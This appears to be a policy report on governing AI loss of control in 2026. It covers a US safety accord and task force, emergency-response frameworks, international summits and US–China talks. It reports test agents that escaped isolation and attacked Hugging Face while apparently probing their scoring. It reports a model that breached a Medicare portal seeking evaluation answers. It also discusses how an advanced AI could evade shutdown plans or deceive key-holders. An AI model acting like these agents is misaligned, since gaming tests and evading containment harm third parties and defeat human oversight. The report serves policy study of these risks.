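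No court can make the companies comply with the Accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". Illinois, by contrast, will be able to fine a company that skips its outside audit. The Accord also appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

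Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies rent out the kind of computers that an escaped model would need. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. That sentence could help a legislator, because the six industry leaders who signed could not easily call a bill with the same four requirements unworkable.

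### A new name for AI

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms. According to 1news.az's Russian-language report *Белый дом*, the White House argued that the new name better conveys what the technology can do and that "artificial" suggests mere imitation.

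The order doesn't change what developers may do, but it makes the danger harder to discuss. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would cover even a spam filter, so a federal official who wanted to warn about superintelligence in the researchers' sense would now need a different word. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, which could restore the distinction between AI and superintelligence or write the confusion into law.

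### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the Accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Few task forces have such senior members, and this one reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

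The White House has published little about the Super Intelligence Force's powers. Press accounts of its charter, collected in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, list risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, along with biosecurity. The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on these risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. As of early December, the Force does not appear to have published any recommendations.

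The most promising item in the reported charter is whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. This requirement would give federal officials some of the information they gave up in January 2025, although Biden's rule covered training plans and test results rather than incidents. It would also help in cases like the escaped model that Mengesha and colleagues describe. However, STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes the task as improving the federal response with existing powers, which would probably rule out a broad new requirement.

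MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports on a CNBC interview on 12 October in which Kupor gave the fullest account of the Force's thinking. He argued that companies must test their products before release and notify the government of problems, and that officials should be able to verify their claims. "We're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies' assurances, he said. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check and enforce compliance. That would bring the Accord's third and fourth promises close to regulation. He opposed slowing development, arguing that rival countries would continue theirs.

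Clayton has put more weight on competition. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he sees the way financial regulators manage risk as a model. Parts of that model would suit frontier AI well, since bank supervisors can examine a bank's books and order changes before it fails. But statutes give them those powers, and the Force has none of its own. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

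### What Trump has said and what his officials have done

Trump has dismissed existential risk more bluntly than most heads of government. In a post on 19 September he called such worries a hoax, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O que é a força-tarefa criada por Trump para política federal*. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and criticised people who warn that AI could "kill us all". He also said in that speech that the government would monitor the technology and could use existing law enforcement powers, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. When Amodei wrote publicly about loss of control and called for a slower pace, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation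 of Super Intelligence Force*.

The president is sceptical that AI could cause extinction, but his administration has acted on dangers from AI when officials could point to a specific method of attack and a possible foreign beneficiary. In June it took a leading American company's best product off the market over a weakness that the company considered trivial. The administration's measures differ a good deal in what they cover.

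| Measure | Force on developers | Dangers covered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Duty to report | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Legally binding until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Weapons and cyberattacks; research on controlling AI | Stated |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None | Cyberattacks | Binding on agencies only |
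| Export controls, June 2026 | Licence requirement | Foreign misuse, especially for cyberattacks | Actually used, for 18 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers; unintended hacking by models | Stated |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None | Many, mostly to infrastructure and security | Stated |

Since Biden's reporting rule ended, the only federal measure described here that has bound a developer targeted misuse by people. The measures that touch on models escaping human control are a research proposal and a set of voluntary promises. Some of the cyber work would help with both problems, since repaired software is harder for any intruder, human or AI, to break into, and testers who examine a model's hacking skills may notice other worrying behaviour. But no federal office has clear responsibility for loss of control, and the order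 on early access gives testers no reason to look for it.

### Bills and investigations in Congress

Two bills would address the problem directly. The first, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to remain able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt to a dangerous system, according to Veja. It resembles the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047, but adds an official who can give the order. Such a requirement works for copies of a model that the company still controls, but would not help much with a copy running on servers the company cannot find. It is therefore most useful early, when officials may still be unsure that anything is wrong.

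The second is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill with the broad definition of loss of control, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for dealing with superintelligence. The bill would give federal testers the guaranteed access that Britain's institute lacks, and its daily fine would also be a far stronger deterrent than California's penalties.

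Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Meanwhile, legislators and regulators are investigating what has already happened. Hawley began investigating OpenAI in September over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers. It could therefore pursue a developer that lied about its safeguards, but it would find it much harder to use the same law against one that openly took a reckless risk during internal research.

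## Emergency plans for an AI system out of control

Testing, licensing and safety laws are meant to keep AI systems under control. If they fail, officials will have to find out quickly what has happened, and someone will need the authority to respond. Governments have made such plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks for decades. Their published plans for AI are much less developed, and researchers outside government have written most of the detailed proposals.

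Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as the US government's standard guide to computer security incidents does. A government also has to arrange in advance how it will hear of an incident and who will take charge, so its preparations fall under five headings:

- Detect: monitoring by developers and cloud companies, and officials able to check it.
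- Report: a channel that someone watches at all hours, and a duty on companies to use it.
- Lead: one office, chosen in advance, that takes charge and knows whom to call.
- Contain: legal power to make data centres, cloud companies and network operators cut a system off.
- Recover: a way to confirm that the system is gone, and enough food, medicine and electricity to get through the disruption.

Officials also have to rehearse the sequence, because a legal power is of little use if they don't know how to invoke it at short notice.

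### Detecting an escape

Developers see far more of what their models do than any government. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that early warning depends on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

Somani and her co-authors found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes seven indicators, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of vulnerable users. A laboratory can look for these in its own records, but officials outside the company would rarely see them. Governments could more easily monitor the computers that a large AI system needs, and Somani and her co-authors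 recommend tracking computing resources. But the advocacy group The Future Society points out that no US agency can currently verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented test of detection so far. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the company's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The nonprofit METR, which investigated, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scoring them. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and then moved to contain them.

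The European Commission's questions to OpenAI, Senator Hawley's investigation and the White House Accord all came in September or October, far too late to help stop an attack in progress, though they may help prevent the next one.

### The Medicare portal breach

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found one in Australia. In June, an unreleased model looking for answers during an evaluation had got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records.

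Documents tabled in Canberra on 23 November record what happened next. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Days are counted from the date of the breach in US time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has logged the incident | At most 55 |
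| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency sees the email | 85 |
| About 20 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | About 94 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

Detection failed first and caused the longest delay. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its model had done, and the Australian authorities did not notice at all. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

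The failure to report is harder to excuse, because by then the company knew. OpenAI waited at least 29 days and then wrote to a publicly listed email address. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more facts first, but conceded that giving people partial information early is better. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one New York has adopted, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, though New York's law might not cover a breach that hurt nobody.

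The Australian government then took nine days to tell its prime minister. This was a small part of the total delay, but the part the government could most easily have fixed by itself, with a dedicated address for such reports and a rule about whom to tell. The delay seems to have done little direct harm, but if the system had been copying itself across Australian networks, it would have had a 12-week head start on anyone trying to stop it.

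Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. His government set up a task force and began reviewing its computer systems. It is also considering whether OpenAI broke the law and whether to require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome such a requirement. It also promised to notify victims immediately in future, and is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025.

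By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, Information Age reports. The search through about 50 petabytes of data was using about 7,000 specialised processors and costing more than US$500,000 a day. No government could do this work without the company's records, and few could do it quickly even with them. A country like Australia therefore benefits more from prompt reporting than from any plan to detect such breaches by itself.

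### Deciding who leads

Mengesha and colleagues found in their pilot study that having someone ready to take charge once a report arrives was among the most widely useful things a government could prepare. They built a library of 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible, for example in whether AI had already begun to improve itself. For each scenario they asked whether a government capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

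The researchers rated 13 capabilities, and all but one generally needed preparation in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But the researchers rated mobilising institutions as decisive to the outcome in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting a model's deployment. There are too few ratings to rely on the exact figures. Still, it makes sense that good coordination would help in nearly any crisis but rarely be enough to resolve it.

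Mengesha's team recommends that each government name a lead institution for every class of AI crisis and check its contacts with laboratories, cloud companies and allied regulators. Neither step costs much. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign policy think tank, says governments should give AI safety institutes formal mandates to respond to crises, funding to do so, and trigger conditions set in advance. An institute such as Britain's AISI would be a natural source of technical advice in an emergency, but a poor choice to run the whole response, which might involve police, hospitals and power companies it has never dealt with.

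*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND researchers ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to recommend what the president should do. They wanted completely different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, the United States might want to retaliate, but if nobody controlled the agents, it would probably need China's help.

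Participants therefore asked for a quick way to identify an attacker, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI, because it had already spread widely. That pessimism partly reflects the scenario, since its designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence of how advisers might argue than of what would work. Governments may have held similar rehearsals without publishing the results.

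### Containing the system

A lead office needs legal powers to act effectively. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience examined Britain's readiness for serious AI incidents, including attacks on critical infrastructure and misuse by terrorists, and concluded that officials lacked the emergency powers they would need. It recommended powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency, TIME reported. Whittaker summarises the recommendations in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon.

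British ministers could respond with temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. But lawyers would have to draft the regulations while the system was spreading, and cloud companies would have to work out how to carry out a kind of order they had never received. To settle the matter beforehand, some MPs proposed an amendment in 2026 that would let the Secretary of State disable AI operations in an emergency, whether a person was misusing the system or it was acting by itself, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal “kill switch” for rogue AI systems*. The government had not approved the amendment when TechRound covered it.

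Mengesha's team notes that the power to switch off an AI model works best in the country where the computers are. Australia, for example, would need American help to switch off a model running in an American data centre.

Officials also need to know when to use the power. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A playbook by Stix and colleagues offers a possible starting point. It places 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for severity. The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is the level of damage at which the US government treats an event as a national one. Officials already use this test, which is an advantage, but it would be a bad trigger for emergency action because a model that had copied itself onto thousands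 of servers and remained inactive would not yet have caused any damage.

Gruetzemacher argues that the right way to contain a system depends on how control was lost. In an accidental case, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, the trouble should stop once someone breaks the connections between them. Automatic circuit breakers would suit this, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too quickly. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately resists human control and adapts to whatever responders do, so they need a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. He matches both kinds to three classes of severity:

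| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of the national network, limits on computing | Partial or full network shutdown, denial of computing power, joint action with other countries |
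| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic damage, to prevent extinction |

Nobody has tried this planning framework in a real emergency. It deliberately leaves out detection and verification, although officials would need both to know which column applied. They might easily guess wrong in the first few hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without instructions, which would put them in the accidental column, yet they also got round their developer's isolation measures. Officials who treated an adversarial system as an accident might cut its connections, declare the emergency over and switch everything back on too early.

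Gruetzemacher separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation. Responders first stop the system from spreading, and must then remove it before they relax any restrictions. With a runaway group of trading programs, neutralisation might only mean disabling whatever let them coordinate. An adversarial system could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices or persuade someone to restore it. The hardest practical question in his scheme is probably how officials would become confident that no copy remained.

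Some measures are worth having mainly for the worst cases. Mengesha's team looked for capabilities that only the existential scenarios required, and all the ones they found were ways to contain computing power, models, their deployment or the infrastructure around them. This result is tentative because only seven scenarios in the library counted as existential, but it gives officials a short list to work from.

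### Living through the shutdown

The most drastic containment measures could kill a great many people, because supply chains depend on digital networks and hospitals depend on electricity. A minister who expected mass deaths from a shutdown would hesitate to order one, perhaps until it was too late to work. Gruetzemacher therefore counts stored food, secure supplies of medicine and backup power as protection against AI, because they make a shutdown less harmful and so easier to authorise.

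This is one of the more persuasive proposals in the field, partly because it doesn't depend on the argument about superintelligence. The same stores and generators would help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more commercial starting point. He expects damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies give agents more to do, and argues that resilience should be a core part of any national AI strategy. But stockpiles cost money every year, and governments tend to run them down when there is no emergency.

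### What governments have published

China has the most developed published system for AI emergencies. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025, following a draft in December 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It also recommends that companies prepare for incidents and review their own performance afterwards.

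The guide is useful, but it is written for companies that offer AI services to the public, and its categories come from an existing Chinese standard for security incidents. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among many other problems. It is much clearer about what a company should do about a hacked chatbot than about what a provincial governor should do about a model that had escaped. The law behind the four phases is binding, but the guide is only a stated commitment on this report's scale.

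OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The response was quick, but it addressed an ordinary risk in institutions the state already controlled. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations for AI catastrophes underdeveloped. Their proposals, which are not government policy, include regular rehearsals and cooperation with computing providers to watch for AI systems that copy themselves.

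The UK government's *Resilience Action Plan*, published in July 2025, covers emergencies in general. Under it, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment and, for the first time, had critics look for weaknesses in the results. Because the national risk register treats AI as a slow-moving risk, Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as the only way Britain can currently prepare for a sudden AI emergency. But they found no body responsible for working out what such an emergency would require across departments. The Cabinet committee on AI that Andy Burnham announced in November would be an obvious choice for that job. Britain's general assessment counts as "actually used", while its planning for loss of control has barely reached the "stated" grade.

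The United States has long experience of this kind of planning. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published a list of the capabilities the country would need in an emergency, based on 15 scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios involved terrorism, and the list continued to reflect that emphasis long after other threats had grown. Anyone writing AI scenarios now risks the same problem. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the federal government's ability to detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control, and drew on methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning.

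Federal policy since then has been modest. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes adding AI to agencies' procedures for responding to cyber incidents, which would help with a compromised government chatbot and perhaps with an AI agent that breaks into computer systems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the administration still needed to prepare despite its preference for innovation, and urged it to make policymakers more aware and quicker to respond. According to The Future Society, no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

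### Whether a plan could work against a far more capable system

A superintelligent system might defeat all of these plans. It could read the published ones and avoid triggering them until it had spread too far to remove. It could also act before a committee could meet, or persuade the people able to shut it down to leave it running. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

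In a preliminary analysis published by RAND in 2025, Michael Vermeer examined three ways governments could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, or releasing a specialised AI to hunt the first one. He concluded that these tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective, and that the hunting AI might itself get out of control. He also concluded that a country acting alone at short notice would run great risks and probably still fail.

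Gruetzemacher accepts that a response plan is useless once control cannot be regained. He proposes preparing the physical world so that fewer situations reach that point. Power stations could have rapid shutdown switches that only a person can operate by hand, and robots could require a cryptographic key held by people to operate. These measures have to be in place before they are needed. However clever an AI system is, it cannot violate the laws of physics or easily break sound cryptography. It could still deceive the person who holds the key, so the measures would make a takeover harder and easier to notice but would not rule it out.

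The better argument for emergency plans concerns systems weaker than a superintelligence. The agents that got into Hugging Face and Medicare damaged their victims' security, but they were pursuing test results, and their developer could switch them off once it knew what they were doing. AISI stopped its own misbehaving agents within about an hour of noticing them. Before superintelligence, there may be several generations of systems that can escape and do great harm but cannot outwit every responder. Emergency plans would be most valuable in that period. Nobody knows how long it will last, and it could be short if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

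Stix and colleagues doubt that the world can entirely avoid a serious threat of this kind. They expect competition to push companies and governments into giving AI systems more access to important infrastructure, until an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the problem of AI pursuing the wrong goals. They reach this conclusion by reasoning through possible futures, without estimating their probabilities. Their main practical advice is to limit each system's access and what it may do without permission, starting with systems used in power grids, armed forces and AI research.

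## International agreements and the US–China channel

A country can test models, regulate its developers and write a good emergency plan, and still suffer a catastrophe that begins abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each run one AI project, and each project has an independent 10% chance of causing human extinction. The combined risk is 19%. If one country stops, its citizens still face a 10% risk. The gain from stopping alone could be even smaller, because the other country might hire the idle engineers and speed up.

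A country with no frontier AI developers has no frontier development of its own to stop. In a panel discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared this position to running a busy airport without making aircraft. Singapore still has to care how Boeing and Airbus build the planes that land there.

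To rely on one another's restraint, governments would need to agree on a limit clear enough that everyone could recognise a breach, a way to check compliance, and a penalty for violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a clear ban but no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. With AI, inspectors would have nothing to check, because governments have not yet agreed on any limit to how capable a system may be.

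### Four summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three other governments have since hosted follow-up summits. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration. The table gives the wording in each declaration that comes closest to addressing extreme risk.

| Summit text | Closest wording | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
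| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The US and Britain |
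| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

The language became more specific in Seoul, where ministers described systems that might deceive people, get round safeguards and copy themselves. It became much weaker at the next two summits. In Paris, governments praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but added almost nothing about extreme risk. In New Delhi, they mostly listed voluntary projects to spread the benefits of AI.

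More countries signed as the wording weakened, partly because the hosts, France and India, had shifted the discussion from frontier safety to investment, access and adoption, which interest far more countries. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text dealt too little with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told that summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

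Governments have kept the promises that were easy to keep. At Bletchley they agreed to keep meeting and to support a shared scientific assessment, and they have done both. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Most of the large American developers did so, though some other signatories missed the deadline. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

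The ministers in Seoul promised to work out, in time for the Paris summit, the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards. Agreed thresholds would have given governments the start of a common limit, but the Paris statement contained none. Switzerland plans to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### Shared science and testing

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley agreement, is probably the most useful product of the series. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the British government provides its secretariat. The second edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from over 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, TIME reported.

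The experts concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving at some, such as working for long periods without help. They disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. The break-ins of July 2026 are consistent with the main conclusion, since the developer could still switch those agents off, but they bore out a warning Bengio gave in New Delhi that February. Asked what had changed most in a year, he chose AI agents and said that "AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight".

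The report deliberately recommends no policies, so a government can accept everything in it without acting. According to Digital Watch, Bengio suggested adding a list of policy options and their likely consequences, still without choosing among them.

Governments also agreed in Seoul to link their testing institutes. Nine countries and the EU launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, and it later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and run joint tests, but they have no duty to warn one another about a dangerous model.

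### The UN and the Council of Europe

The United Nations includes China and most of the countries without a testing institute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, while 117 countries voted in favour.

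In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States, Britain, the EU and Israel signed on the first day. Signing alone does not bind a country, and the treaty takes effect only after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

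The treaty mostly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law against ordinary harms. It obliges governments to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to consider whether particular uses need a moratorium or a ban. But it exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would hardly apply to a developer that lost control of a model in its own laboratory.

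On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The Council could in theory impose a limit on every country, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it is unlikely to adopt any serious restriction that they have not both already accepted.

### How Washington and Beijing came to talk

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. Follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four people who attended recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally regarded any American proposal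 for limits "as being a trap".

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested. Officials in both capitals suddenly changed their minds in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center still saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

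The first US–China dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. It helps that both have direct access to their presidents, but having trade negotiators handle AI also makes it easier for either side to exchange a safety measure for a concession on tariffs or chips.

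### What they agreed in September

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called the talks a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the two governments' accounts differed on a more important point.

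| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue; both leaders agreed to use the term | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A means of calming serious incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must remain under human control; no mention of military limits |

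Both September texts leave out details that matter more than the disagreement over the name. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

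A working channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, officials in Beijing might reasonably think the US government had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government could currently convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack. The channel would give them a known place to call, but a government planning a real attack would also claim it was an accident, so the caller would need to provide technical evidence.

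Washington would also need to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to do the notifying. The United States has no such federal reporting rule for AI developers. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, an American ally, about the Medicare breach, and a delay like that would make a hotline to Beijing useless.

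Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an agenda for the November talks that would fill some of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* says the two sides could define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't comply. It also proposes bringing more countries into the discussion. The agenda is not an official negotiating position, but it treats a model's escape as something to report within a deadline, only two years after Chinese delegates called the idea academic.

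### Whether the November exchange took place

The planned exchange does not seem to have taken place by early December, and neither government appears to have reported holding it. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, gave no date and referred a reporter to the responsible department. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the next round as due that month. The exchange may have happened in private, but secrecy would be odd for a meeting meant partly to build confidence.

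Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to share their methods of testing advanced models and to set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he instead described an agreement on military use, under which AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

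If that is accurate, the new understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear pledge but is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, points out that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

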